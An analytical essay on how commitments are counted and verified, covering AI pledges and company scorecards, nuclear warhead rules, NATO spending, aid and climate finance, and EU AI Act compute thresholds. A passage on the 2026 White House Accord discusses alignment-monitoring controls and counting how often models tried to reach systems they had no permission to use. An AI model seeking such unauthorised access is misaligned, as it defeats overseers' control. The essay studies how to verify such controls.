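Türkiye and ITU launched the Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge on 16 November 2026, during the COP31 climate talks. It asks governments and organisations to reduce AI's environmental impact and to help poorer countries use AI against climate change. It had 90 endorsements at launch, including nine from countries, and Alibaba was the only big technology company to endorse it. But Türkiye's industry minister reported 80 declarations of support and 271 concrete commitments that day, according to Anadolu Agency's *Antalya Yapay Zeka Taahhüdü'ne 80 destek beyanı,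 271 somut taahhüt* (2026). He may have been using an earlier list.

There can be more commitments than signatories because each signatory can choose several from a list. The minister's figures work out at about 3.4 commitments per signatory. In the annex for governments in COP31's *Antalya Artificial Intelligence Pledge*, governments tick boxes to indicate their "interest and priorities". One option is to start publishing an inventory of the energy use and greenhouse gas emissions of the country's digital sector. Another is to "progressively require" that AI infrastructure run on low-emission power.

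Counting boxes treats all of these choices as equal. Anyone can check whether a government has published an emissions inventory. It is much harder to say when a government has broken a promise to act progressively, since the options on measurement and infrastructure set no amounts or deadlines. Yet a government that ticked three vague boxes would add three times as much to the count as one that ticked only the inventory.

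ITU (2026) announced that signatories "commit to measurable actions". Under the pledge's terms, its objectives are voluntary and "create no new obligations". The two statements are compatible because a country can measure something it has no duty to do, but a reader who saw only the announcement would probably expect more than the pledge requires. Signatories will review their collective progress at each year's climate talks from COP32 until 2030, so a signatory that does nothing may not stand out.

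The number 90 is also a poor measure of how much of the AI industry the pledge covers. If Google, Microsoft and Amazon all signed, the count would rise only to 93, even though those three operate a large share of the world's data centres. The signatories' combined share of data-centre electricity use would be a more useful figure, though someone would have to estimate it.

Companies outside the pledge can still have targets. Amazon declined to comment on the pledge but said it aims to cut the carbon intensity of its electricity (the emissions per unit) by 65 per cent between 2019 and 2030. This target has an amount, a baseline and a deadline, which makes it easier to check than most of the boxes in the annex. But total emissions could still grow. If Amazon met the target exactly but used four times as much electricity in 2030 as in 2019, its emissions from electricity would be 40 per cent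 higher.

The count also depends on the date, because ITU still invites endorsements on its *Green Digital Action* page and the pledge stays open until COP32 at the end of 2027. According to ITU's *Countries and organizations step up Green Digital Action after COP29*, 75 countries and over 1,170 other organisations supported an earlier declaration on digital technology, from the COP29 talks in 2024. A year later ITU put the figures at 82 countries and nearly 1,800 companies and organisations. The earlier totals are the fairer comparison with Antalya's launch-day figure, and they are far higher than it.

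### Sixteen companies in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, are also voluntary. They started with only 16 signatories, but these included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The full list is in Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* The Seoul list is more useful than Antalya's list of 90 names for finding out whether the developers of the most advanced models have made a promise.

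The 16 Seoul companies all signed the same eight commitments. They agreed to publish, before the next summit in February 2025, a framework for managing severe risks from their models. An outsider could therefore check 16 websites after the deadline and count the frameworks. But each company sets its own thresholds for unacceptable risk, so the limits could differ from one framework to the next.

Signatories differ greatly in importance. Inflection AI counts as one of the 16 signatories, although Microsoft had hired most of its staff two months earlier. The governments behind a declaration can be just as hard to count. Wang and colleagues give 29 for the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, counting 28 countries plus the EU, although several of the 28 are EU members.

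### Scoring the White House commitments of 2023

A company can sign a commitment and then do nothing, so researchers have tried to count results as well. In July 2023 the White House announced eight voluntary commitments on the safety, security and trustworthiness of AI. Seven companies signed at first, eight more joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Wang and colleagues scored all 16 companies on what they had shown publicly by the end of 2024.

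The commitments contain no test for deciding whether a company has kept them, so Wang and colleagues wrote one. They divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment to protect model weights (a model's parameters, which a thief could use to run it) became three:

- whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment;
- whether it has a programme to detect threats from insiders;
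- whether it limits access to staff who need it for their work.

With 16 companies, this gave 480 scores. Two of the researchers scored each one independently. They agreed on 363, or 76 per cent, which is a respectable rate, but disagreed on the other 117, almost a quarter of the total. The whole group then discussed and settled those.

OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 per cent), and Apple came last with four (13 per cent). The average was 53 per cent. Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off date, while the others had at least 15 months to publish something.

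These percentages count every indicator equally, so commitments with more indicators make up more of a company's score. Public reporting, with seven indicators, makes up 23 per cent, while the security of model weights makes up 10 per cent. If each of the eight commitments counted equally, the average would be 49 per cent, and Stability AI, which makes image generators, would drop from 37 to 30 per cent.

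The most widely quoted result is that companies averaged only 17 per cent on securing model weights. Wang and colleagues give this figure in their summary, but their detailed results give 23 per cent. The difference comes from how they score Palantir, a data-analysis company that, as far as they know, does not develop frontier models. Their scoring tables give Palantir a pass by default on all three indicators because they don't apply to it, but the summary lists it among the companies that scored zero.

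| Treatment of Palantir | Points | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Fails all three indicators | 8 of 48 | 17% |
| Left out | 8 of 45 | 18% |
| Passes all three by default | 11 of 48 | 23% |

Leaving Palantir out seems most sensible, because a company cannot keep or break a promise about something it does not have. The result is still very low, but default passes matter more to Palantir's own score. It also got four for watermarking, because its main product does not generate images or sound. Half of its 14 points came from indicators that did not apply to it, and removing those indicators lowers its score from 47 per cent to 30 per cent.

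Meta's zero on securing weights is harder to interpret, because Wang and colleagues scored the company on Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download. The White House commitment covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights. Meta presumably had some of those too, so a default pass would have been too generous, but its zero does not mean the same thing as a zero for a company that releases no weights.

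A zero in this study means the researchers did not find sufficient public evidence from the company itself. They did not use leaks or press reports. A company that took no action therefore gets the same score as one that acted but did not disclose it. Anthropic, for example, got no point for limiting access to weights because its published policy described access controls without specifically applying them to weights. Clarifying this in one sentence might have raised its score to match OpenAI's.

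Suppose Northgate, the large invented laboratory, meets 27 of the 30 indicators but publishes evidence for only 18. Larkfield, the start-up, meets 18 and publishes evidence for all of them. If only indicators with published evidence count, both score 60 per cent, although Northgate meets nine more indicators.

Leaving out indicators for which there is no evidence either way rewards secrecy. If the public record shows that Northgate has met 18 indicators and failed one, Northgate scores 18 out of 19, or 95 per cent, but it could have scored 100 per cent by hiding the failure. Counting missing evidence as failure at least gives companies a reason to publish evidence.

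Wang and colleagues defend their rule partly by arguing that companies control their own scores, because they decide what to disclose, and that this makes comparisons fairer. The companies had made their promises publicly and spoken in favour of transparency, so it was reasonable to judge them on what the public could see. The researchers concede that only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and that describing security measures in full could weaken those measures. But for each of the three indicators on model weights, at least one company had published enough to pass, which suggests that the others could say more without helping thieves.

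This is a good defence of the rule as a measure of public accountability, but the rule does not establish that companies broke their promises, and the 17 per cent figure is easy to misread that way. A fairer summary would show how many indicators were met, failed and unknown. For Northgate, these numbers would be 18, 1 and 11, so its true score would lie between 60 and 97 per cent.

A high score does not prove that the commitments changed anything. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities, which they have a commercial reason to do. The first seven signatories averaged 69 per cent and the next eight 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. They recommend that future commitments state what evidence would be sufficient, and suggest that companies publish a report after six months. Such a report could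 help show whether a company did anything it would not otherwise have done.

### The White House Accord's first deadlines

The Accord of September 2026 now has dates that outsiders can check its signatories against. CNA (2026) reports that administration officials met the companies on 3 December and that the White House then announced several milestones. The later list of companies has SpaceX in place of xAI, which SpaceX owns. Someone who combined it with the original list could count seven signatories instead of six.

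The table pairs each milestone with evidence that would show a company had met it.

| Deadline | Milestone | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | The name of the team's head, the auditor's name, and the date and scope of the contract |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment and stop unexpected access to other systems | A published description of the process |
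| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | The members' names and business ties, the date of the meeting and a summary of its findings |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place | The text of the standards and an auditor's confirmation that the company applies them |

A company could hire its auditor on 31 December and meet the milestone before the auditor had examined any models. The scope of the contract therefore matters more than the hiring, because it determines whether the auditor can examine unreleased models and publish criticism without the company's approval. A scorer would also have to decide whether to count the team and the auditor as one indicator or two. A company that formed the team but hired nobody from outside would score zero with one indicator and 50 per cent with two.

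The milestone on controls requires only an announcement by the end of December, so a detailed press release would satisfy it. Showing that the controls work would take more evidence, such as how often a company's models tried to reach systems they had no permission to use and how many of those attempts the controls stopped. The company could also have testers stage such attempts. The number of attempts alone would be hard to interpret, because it could rise when models behave worse or when monitoring improves.

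The wording on board committees is weak: each company "will aim to" hold the meeting by 31 January, so one that tried to arrange it and failed would still have met the commitment. If the committee meets, it may have only a month of the auditor's work to review. Minutes would prove that the meeting took place, but only a summary of the questions and findings would show whether the members examined the company's compliance or just listened to a presentation.

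The White House statement, as CNA reports it, does not set the "minimum" for the internal standards. If each company writes its own standard, all six could succeed with different ones, and the company with the least demanding standard would find it easiest. Publishing the texts would let outsiders compare them. The auditor could then test whether each company applied its standard on 31 January, including to models that only its own staff use. If a company publishes nothing, a scorer using Wang and colleagues' method would give it a zero, while the White House could accept the company's word and count the milestone as met.

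## How older international agreements fought over their counts

Governments have argued over counts like these for decades. Nuclear treaties have limited warheads, NATO sets a minimum for defence spending, and rich countries have promised poorer ones specific amounts of aid and climate finance. Only the nuclear treaties legally bound governments to a number. The rest are political promises, though a country can write one into its own law, as Britain did with its aid target.

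### One bomber, one warhead

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. It also limited each to 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and to 800 launchers and heavy bombers whether deployed or not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*.

Article III of the treaty, which NTI reproduces, sets the counting rules. A missile counted as one warhead for each re-entry vehicle (the shell that protects a warhead as it falls back through the atmosphere) on it. A deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead however many it could carry, and an American B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles.

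The negotiators of START I, the preceding treaty from 1991, assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile and bomber instead of counting re-entry vehicles directly, as the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains. Each of the first 150 American bombers equipped with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads. The table applies both rules to an invented fleet of 60 B-52s.

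| Way of counting | Warheads for 60 B-52s |
|---|---|
| New START | 60 |
| START I | 600 |
| Full load of cruise missiles | 1,200 |

A country with this fleet and another 1,490 warheads on its missiles would be exactly at New START's limit of 1,550, but it could deliver 2,690.

The figure was low partly because neither country kept nuclear weapons loaded on its bombers from day to day, so an inspector who looked inside one would normally have found nothing. The weapons were in storage, and counting them there would have meant letting the other side into very sensitive buildings. Bombers are large, few in number and visible from space, so the negotiators accepted an inaccurate number that each country could check. They also had a second reason to keep the count low. Bombers take hours to reach their targets and can turn back, so both governments considered them less suited to a surprise attack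 than missiles, and START I had already counted bomber weapons at less than their full number.

The US State Department fact sheet *Central Warhead and Delivery Vehicle Limits of the New START Treaty* described the new warhead limit as 30 per cent below the 2002 Moscow Treaty's and 74 per cent below START I's. *The “New START” Agreement*, published on the commentary site New Paradigms Forum, objected that the Moscow Treaty had set a range of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads and that the 30 per cent was measured from the top of it. A country already at the bottom of the range would have to remove only 150 warheads, or less than 9 per cent.

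Because New START counted each bomber as one warhead, a country with more than 1,550 deployed weapons might not have had to remove any. For example, a country with 1,200 weapons on missiles and 500 at the bases of its 60 bombers would have had 1,700 deployed weapons but a New START total of 1,260. It could have added 290 missile warheads and still complied. The 74 per cent figure has a similar weakness, because it compares totals that follow different rules. But the treaty's limit of 700 missiles and bombers restricted how far a country could use the bomber loophole. A country at that limit would have had to give up missiles to add bombers.

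The two governments extended the treaty for five years in February 2021, and the rule stayed the same until the treaty expired in February 2026. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. Satellites could still count bombers, but nobody could inspect a missile up close to count its re-entry vehicles, so the cruder of the two rules was easier to check once relations broke down.

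### NATO's 5 per cent

NATO's members have agreed to define defence spending as what national governments spend specifically on the needs of their own armed forces, their allies' forces or the alliance. Military pensions count, but police-style forces such as gendarmes count only to the extent that they can serve as soldiers. For about a decade, members used this definition to measure their spending against a target of 2 per cent of GDP.

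OSW's *NATO summit in The Hague* (2025) reports that NATO members raised the target to 5 per cent by 2035 at the June 2025 summit, in response to President Trump's demands. Under NATO's summit declaration (2025), members are to spend at least 3.5 per cent on core defence, as the old definition counts it. They can count up to 1.5 per cent for protecting infrastructure and networks, preparing civilians for emergencies, innovation and strengthening the defence industry.

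*NATO members aim for spending 5% of GDP on defense*, from the news site The Record (2025), adds energy, supply chains and logistics to the list. According to a policy brief from the Brussels research centre CSDS (2025), members have a long-standing and fairly detailed definition of defence expenditure but had yet to define the scope of the new category precisely.

Suppose a country with a GDP of $1 trillion spends $20 billion on defence under the old definition. It also spends $12 billion on railways, ports, cybersecurity and emergency planning, all of which it can argue belong in the new category. On the day of the summit, its total rises from 2 to 3.2 per cent of GDP without any new spending. To reach 5 per cent, it needs another $3 billion in related spending and $15 billion in core defence spending. Italian ministers suggested in 2025 that a planned €13.5 billion bridge to Sicily might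 qualify, because troops could cross it.

CSDS is only partly right to describe the 5 per cent target as a symbolic threshold that would offer Trump a symbolic win. The declaration sets a floor for core spending and a ceiling for related spending, so a country can't make up for low core spending by building more bridges. The core target alone rose from 2 to 3.5 per cent under an unchanged definition, a large increase for most members. Janes' *NATO leaders agree to invest 5% of GDP on defence and security* (2025) estimates that meeting the goal would take another $912 billion a year by 2035, for a total of $2.36 trillion.

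Spain objected to counting money at all. Its prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, said before the summit that Spain could supply the forces NATO had asked of it for 2.1 per cent of GDP. NATO has separate targets for forces and equipment, and the declaration lists meeting them as one purpose of the 3.5 per cent. If Spain is right about its costs, it could meet the military targets and still miss the spending target. Another country could do the reverse by overpaying for its tanks. But spending percentages are public and easy to compare, while the details of what each country must supply are mostly secret.

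The members also agreed to count direct contributions to Ukraine's defence and arms industry. For the country in the example, $2 billion of this support adds 0.2 percentage points. Each member must submit yearly plans showing a credible path to the core target, and the alliance will review the balance of spending in 2029.

### Donors who value their own gifts

The main measure of aid is official development assistance, or ODA. The Development Assistance Committee, a group of donor governments at the OECD, decides what counts, and countries that receive aid have no vote. Donors care about the total partly because the UN set a target in 1970 for them to give 0.7 per cent of national income. Britain made that target law in 2015, according to the UK government.

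#### Refugees in the donor country

Donors may count some of what they spend at home on refugees from developing countries as official development assistance (ODA), but only for the first year. The specific instructions date from 1988, according to the OECD's *The elephant in the room* (2023). Campaigners pressing for tighter rules noted in CONCORD Europe's *CSO recommendations on the clarification of DAC reporting rules for ODA* (2017) that this spending rose from 4.7 per cent of ODA in 2014 to 10.8 per cent in 2016. If a government with a fixed aid budget of $10 billion spends $1.3 billion on housing refugees at home, it has $8.7 billion left for all other aid.

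An annex to the OECD's *Draft updated Converged Statistical Reporting Directives for the Creditor Reporting System* (2026) records that donors also disagreed with one another. Many saw spending on refugees inside donor countries as humanitarian aid, because the same help would count if given in a developing country and the refugees' needs are the same in either place. Others replied that the money comes from domestic budgets under domestic laws and does nothing to develop the country the refugee left. Some donors do not report this spending at all.

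In October 2017 the committee adopted the OECD's *Clarifications to the Statistical Reporting Directives on In-Donor Refugee Costs* (2017), which took effect at once. They gave donors their first comprehensive list of eligible and ineligible costs, according to Devex's *OECD DAC clarifies rules on in-donor aid spending for refugees*. Many of the distinctions depend on purpose:

- Primary schooling counts, but vocational training does not, because it helps refugees join the donor's economy.
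- A basic language course counts if it helps people get health care or schooling, but not if it belongs to a national integration policy.
- Rescue at sea may count if the patrol's main purpose is to find people in danger, but not if its main purpose is to guard the border.

The committee could not agree on how to count the cost of supporting people whose asylum claims fail. Donors may include this cost until the final rejection, and those that leave it out must say so in their statistics.

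The clarifications made the figures easier to compare, but the amounts remained large. Donor countries' spending on refugees at home reached $29.3 billion in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2025 it was $23.0 billion, or 13.2 per cent of all ODA, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026), a larger share than when the campaigners complained in 2017. In the DAC-CSO Reference Group's *Rich countries slash development aid in a short-sighted move* (2026), they still objected that this spending inflated the total.

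Britain had lowered its aid target to 0.5 per cent of national income, but aid rose to 0.51 per cent in 2022 and 0.58 per cent in 2023 because the government added money for refugee costs at home, which count as aid. In 2025 it decided to cut aid to pay for defence, which lowers its ODA and raises the defence spending it reports to NATO.

#### The gift in a loan

Until 2018, the headline ODA total included aid loans at face value when the donor paid them out, and subtracted repayments of principal as they arrived. The total now includes only the "grant equivalent", which is the part of the loan that amounts to a gift. To find it, a donor estimates what the future repayments are worth today and subtracts that from the loan:

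Grant equivalent = amount lent − present value of repayments

The present value depends on a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which a future payment loses value. The committee set this rate at 9 per cent for loans to the poorest countries, 7 per cent for lower-middle-income countries and 6 per cent for upper-middle-income ones.

In one of the OECD's worked examples, a donor lends 1,000 units to one of the poorest countries for 18 years at 1 per cent interest. At the 9 per cent discount rate, the repayments are worth 510 units today, so the donor gets credit for 490, or 49 per cent of the loan. At 5 per cent, the rate the committee uses for loans to global institutions, the same formula gives only about 30 per cent. That is below the 45 per cent minimum for loans to the poorest countries, so the loan would not count as aid.

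Critics have long objected that these rates are well above what most donor governments pay to borrow. The committee can answer that poor countries would pay far more than 1 per cent on the open market, if they could borrow there at all, so the loan is worth a lot to them. Both points are reasonable, but a rate close to the donor's borrowing cost measures what the donor gives up, while one close to the recipient's borrowing cost measures what the recipient gains.

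Grant equivalents are still better than face values for comparing loans with gifts. The EU paid out $20.4 billion to Ukraine in 2025 under a lending scheme backed by the G7, and the OECD puts the loan's grant equivalent at $2.4 billion. Across all donors, the method raised the 2025 total by only 1.6 per cent compared with the cash method, but it raised Japan's total by 19.9 per cent and cut Canada's by 28.5 per cent. A committee could easily agree on a rule that barely affects the total, then find that it changes how its members rank.

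#### Surplus vaccines

The closest precedent for pricing donated computing time is the dispute over how to value donated Covid-19 vaccines. Under the OECD's rules, a donor should value goods at the market price if there is one, and otherwise at the price it paid. There was hardly a normal market in 2021, when prices ranged from about $2 to $40 a dose and many contracts were confidential.

The OECD's staff recommended a single price of $6.72 per dose, the average for donated doses that Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, had delivered to poorer countries. One member objected, according to the OECD's *Valuation of donations of excess COVID-19 vaccine doses to developing countries* (2022), so the price became guidance instead of an agreed rule. Devex's *Hungary thwarts consensus on vax donation rules* identified the member as Hungary, which used its own purchase prices and reported $36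 million. At $6.72 per dose, it would have reported $22.9 million. Those figures imply that Hungary counted about 3.4 million doses at an average of roughly $10.60 each.

A uniform price can also be too high. The guidance told donors that had given cheaper vaccines to adjust their figures downward, and the OECD says it confirmed with each of them that they had. But Development Initiatives' *Counting excess vaccine donations as ODA inflated aid in 2021* found that Belgium, Czechia and Hungary each recorded about $2.10 per dose of the AstraZeneca vaccine, while Japan, which donated only that vaccine, used $6.72. The same number of doses would therefore add about three times as much to Japan's total. Japan may have paid more, or it may have skipped the adjustment. According to the OECD, the uniform price of $6.72 was in many cases less than donors had paid.

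Many campaigners objected to counting surplus doses at any price. In Eurodad's *CSOs call for entire plan to count donated excess COVID-19 vaccines*, they argued that rich countries had kept vaccines from poorer ones by buying far more than they needed while supplies were short, and that they should get no credit for donating the surplus. The US government also opposed counting surplus doses but offered to accept the plan on conditions, including that it apply only to 2021, Devex reports in *US, Netherlands unconvinced on aid eligibility of surplus vax donations*. In the end, Australia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United States donated surplus doses but left them out of their aid figures. The other donors' surplus doses came to $2.3 billion, or 1.3 per cent of ODA in 2021.

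The campaigners later got most of what they wanted. From 2023, surplus doses count only if a developing country's authorities or an international health body asked for them, according to the OECD's *COVID-19 related activities in official development assistance (ODA)*. Each dose counts at $6.66 and must have at least six months of shelf life left when it arrives. By then the shortage was over and donors had fewer surplus doses to report, so the stricter rule had little effect on the aid they could report.

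### The $100 billion for climate

In 2009 developed countries pledged to raise $100 billion a year by 2020 for climate action in developing countries, but they did not agree on how to count it. Climate Funds Update, which tracks the money, noted in March 2026 that climate finance still had no agreed definition or consistent accounting rules. The table shows three published totals.

| Who counted | Total | What the total includes |
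|---|---|---|
| OECD | $115.9 billion in 2022 | Public finance, with loans at face value, plus export credits and the private investment it helped attract |
| A UN climate finance committee | $58 billion a year, on average, in 2021–22 | Public finance from developed countries |
| Oxfam, the aid charity | $28 billion to $35 billion in 2022 | Public finance, with loans at their estimated gift value and a reduced share of projects with other main aims |

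The OECD found that developed countries first met the goal in 2022, two years late, while Oxfam found that they were less than halfway there. The OECD's total is between three and four times as high as Oxfam's.

About $24 billion of the difference is private investment and export credits, which Oxfam leaves out. Without them, the higher total is about $92 billion of public finance, more than two-thirds of it in loans. Most of the remaining gap comes from how the two organisations value those loans and how much of each project they count as climate work.

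The effects of these choices multiply. Suppose a government lends $100 million for a road, on the same terms as the OECD's example, and 30 per cent of the cost is for flood protection. It can report $100 million if it counts the whole loan, $30 million if it counts only the flood protection, or $14.7 million if it counts only the gift in that $30 million, at a grant element of 49 per cent.

The OECD asks donors to label each aid project according to whether climate is a principal objective, a significant one or not an objective. Climate is a "principal" objective if the donor would not have undertaken the project without it. But the OECD calls these labels descriptive rather than quantitative, so each government has to decide how much of a "significant" project's cost to count. If one government counts 40 per cent and another counts all of it, a $100 million road adds $40 million to the first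 government's total and $100 million to the second's.

The two totals measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't mean that one is inflated. Developed countries had promised to mobilise money from many sources, including private ones, so the OECD's total is closer to what they pledged. It is also a better measure of how much was available to build things, because a country can spend the whole of a loan. Oxfam's total is a better measure of what donors gave up. Neither total shows how much of the money was new, and Climate Funds Update says it is unclear how much of the public finance went beyond existing development aid.

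#### What the 2024 goal settled

Governments agreed on a new climate finance goal in Baku in November 2024. Developing countries wanted developed countries to commit public money, while developed countries wanted a target for money raised from all sources. The agreement set a goal of "at least" $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead", and called for finance from all public and private sources to reach $1.3 trillion.

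The agreement settled how much of the development banks' climate lending can count toward the goal. Banks such as the World Bank have shareholders in both rich and poor countries, and under the old goal only part of their climate lending counted. Now all of it can, including the part backed by money from China and other developing countries. Eleven banks have said they will provide $120 billion a year to low- and middle-income countries by 2030, which would be 40 per cent of the goal.

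The agreement also does not specify how much of the $300 billion must be public money, and it sets no interim targets. It is unclear whether money for damage that climate change has already caused will count. A $300 billion total could therefore consist mostly of grants or mostly of loans and private investment, and the OECD and Oxfam could continue their dispute over the larger sum.

The accompanying promises also have baseline problems. Governments agreed to try to triple what certain climate funds pay out by 2030, measured from 2022. That means going from $1.9 billion to $5.7 billion, according to Climate Funds Update. But 2022 was a low year for these funds compared with the three before it, which makes the target easier to reach.

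In 2025 governments called for efforts to triple finance for adapting to climate change by 2035, without a clear baseline. Developed countries had already promised to double this finance between 2019 and 2025. Tripling the 2019 level would provide only 50% more than that promise, while tripling the doubled level would provide six times the 2019 amount.

### Where AI is harder to count

An AI agreement could copy only part of New START's counting method. Inspectors can see re-entry vehicles and count each as one warhead. Nobody can count a model's abilities that way. Training operations can be counted instead, but the same number of them produces more ability each year as methods improve. Chips are more like missiles because they are physical objects that leave a factory, and most draft AI treaties would count them for that reason. But a limit on chips does not confine a model that a developer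 has already trained. Someone could copy its parameters to another country in an afternoon, which is impossible with a warhead. A few copies could then run there without the large number of chips needed to serve millions of users.

New START had only two parties, with similar arsenals and decades of practice inspecting each other. Frontier AI developers are companies, and some of the most capable are in countries whose governments don't trust each other. A company may also object to an inspection because a competitor could learn from it, a concern that didn't arise at missile bases.

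The disputes over money are closer to those over safety spending. Dollars are easy to count, but donors had to decide what a language course or a sea patrol was for, just as the invented company Northgate would have to decide what its mixed training was for. Governments still had an easier task, because a statistician can find out whether a refugee hostel is open and how long someone stayed there. Even the people who designed a training method may not know whether it makes a model safer or just more useful.

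Development Initiatives could question Japan's $6.72 because donors file detailed records of their aid, and Oxfam could recalculate the climate total because governments report individual projects. AI companies publish nothing comparable about their safety budgets, so outsiders could not recalculate a company's figure in the same way.

Aid donors could also settle their counting rules slowly, because what they were counting changed little. They took 29 years to get from the first specific instructions on refugee costs to a full list of what was eligible, and refugees needed food and shelter throughout. By contrast, in the two years after OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to safety, the most advanced models came to do much of their learning after the initial training run, a stage that many of the original counting methods barely covered.

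## Drafting and revising counting rules for AI

The European Commission took 87 days to turn a draft counting rule for AI models into a final one. Its AI Office, which supervises the companies that provide general-purpose models, opened a consultation on 22 April 2025 and closed it a month later. The Commission showed member states an updated text, then published its guidelines on 18 July, fifteen days before the providers' duties began. The final version raised the training compute threshold that marks a model as general-purpose from 10²² to 10²³ FLOP.

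### From 10²² to 10²³

According to the AI Act's preamble, a model with at least a billion parameters should count as general-purpose if it has trained on "a large amount of data", but the Act doesn't define "large". To address this in the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, officials looked at four existing models of about that size. These had taken 3 × 10²¹, 2 × 10²², 7.5 × 10²² and 1.2 × 10²³ operations to train, and the officials chose 10²² as typical.

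The final list of eight models omits the two with the lowest totals in the draft. The Commission explains in a footnote that non-commercial groups had trained such models purely for research, so the models did not represent those the Act should cover. The median rose from about 4.8 × 10²² to 1.6 × 10²³. Under the new threshold, "a large amount of data" for a model with exactly one billion parameters is about 17 trillion tokens instead of 1.7 trillion.

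The Commission does not appear to have published an estimate of how many models this released. FIZ Karlsruhe argued in its *Statement of the Consultation for the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) that nobody could reliably estimate how many models any such threshold would cover. Powerful open models are easy to adapt, and one entry on the sharing platform Hugging Face can stand for many variants.

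The Commission's examples allow a rough guess at the share of models released by raising the threshold from 10²² to 10²³. The draft and final lists contain ten different models, of which nine exceed 10²² and seven exceed 10²³, so the change released two of the nine, or 22 per cent. Officials did not pick the models at random, and even a random sample this small would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 3 to 60 per cent.

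The changes to the draft helped university groups and, even more, companies that modify models. At Larkfield's prices, training with 10²² operations costs about $11,000, which many university groups can afford, while 10²³ costs about $112,000. The draft would have made a modifier a provider once it used about 3 × 10²¹ operations, whatever the size of the original model. A company that trained an eight-billion-parameter model on another 100 billion tokens would have used 4.8 × 10²¹ operations and become a provider. If the original model had trained on 15 trillion tokens, the final one-third rule would let the company use fifty times that amount before it became one. The AI Office thought few modifications reached even the draft's lower threshold, so this change mattered more for the future than for companies at the time.

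#### What respondents asked for

Most of the objections in four published responses are to using training compute as a measure, and none of the four proposes 10²³. AFME, which represents banks and other financial firms, accepted 10²² for the time being in its *Consultation Response* (2025). But it said compute was not the best metric and wanted officials also to consider the kinds of input a model accepts and its range of tasks. It complained that many developers do not disclose their compute, which leaves their customers unsure of their own duties. The software industry group BSA (2025) warned that a rigid compute threshold would create legal uncertainty and could misidentify which companies the law covers.

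FIZ Karlsruhe rejected both the 10²² FLOP threshold and the use of training compute as the measure. It argued that a product safety regulator checks whether a plastic object has a sharp edge, not how long the manufacturer heated the plastic. Its main example is less convincing. It said that OpenAI's o4-mini, a capable model with about eight billion parameters by its account, already fell below the threshold. A model of that size passes 10²² FLOP after training on 210 billion tokens, and most of the language models in the Commission's annex trained on at least ten trillion.

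*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, filed in the German parliament's lobby register, is more favorable to compute as a measure. It calls compute the most practical measure for now, ahead of the amount of data or money invested, but asks for capability tests as an optional alternative. It also asks the Commission to stop counting compute used to generate synthetic data and to raise the systemic-risk threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶.

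The Commission kept compute as the main measure and exempted only publicly accessible synthetic data. The draft had accepted approximations that changed the result by less than 5 per cent, while the final guidelines allow an error of 30 per cent. The Commission also changed the general-purpose threshold from a presumption to an "indicative criterion", as Orrick points out. Under the draft, a developer above the threshold would have had to show evidence that its model was not general-purpose. The new wording gives both developers and the Commission more room to argue about whether a model is general-purpose.

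Officials also consulted member states and a panel of experts. The Commission does not say who persuaded it to change the number, and the only reason it gives is in the footnote.

The quick redrafting left at least one inconsistency. In the draft, any model that could generate images met the condition on outputs. The final version requires a model to generate images from text, but the Commission's example of picture-sharpening software still treats generating images as enough. This is harmless here because such software does too few things to be general-purpose anyway. In a treaty, a similar inconsistency could let two governments each cite the sentence that suited them.

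### Treaty drafts a thousandfold apart

International drafts disagree far more about numbers. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for controlling frontier AI, none of which any government has adopted. Four set no limits because their authors concentrate on verification. The other four all date from 2025:

- *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher and colleagues;
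- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ramiah and colleagues;
- *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues;
- *Keep the Future Human*, by Aguirre.

| Draft | Ban on training above | Licence or monitoring above | Limits on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for later training | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring from 16 H100s |
| Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None set | None set |
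| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, ban above 10¹⁹ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licence above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second, ban above 10²⁰ |

Much of the gap comes from what each group wants to stop. Scher and colleagues want to halt dangerous progress immediately while people keep using existing AI applications, so their limit must be below what leading developers already use. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That is twenty times Scher and colleagues' limit and twice the limit Ramiah and colleagues chose for their "pause button".

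In their plans to prevent superintelligence, Aguirre and Miotti and colleagues would let companies go beyond GPT-4 with a licence and prohibit only much larger training runs. When they published, no publicly known run had reached 10²⁷ floating-point operations. They are also guessing at how much computation a dangerous system would need, which nobody can reliably work out in advance.

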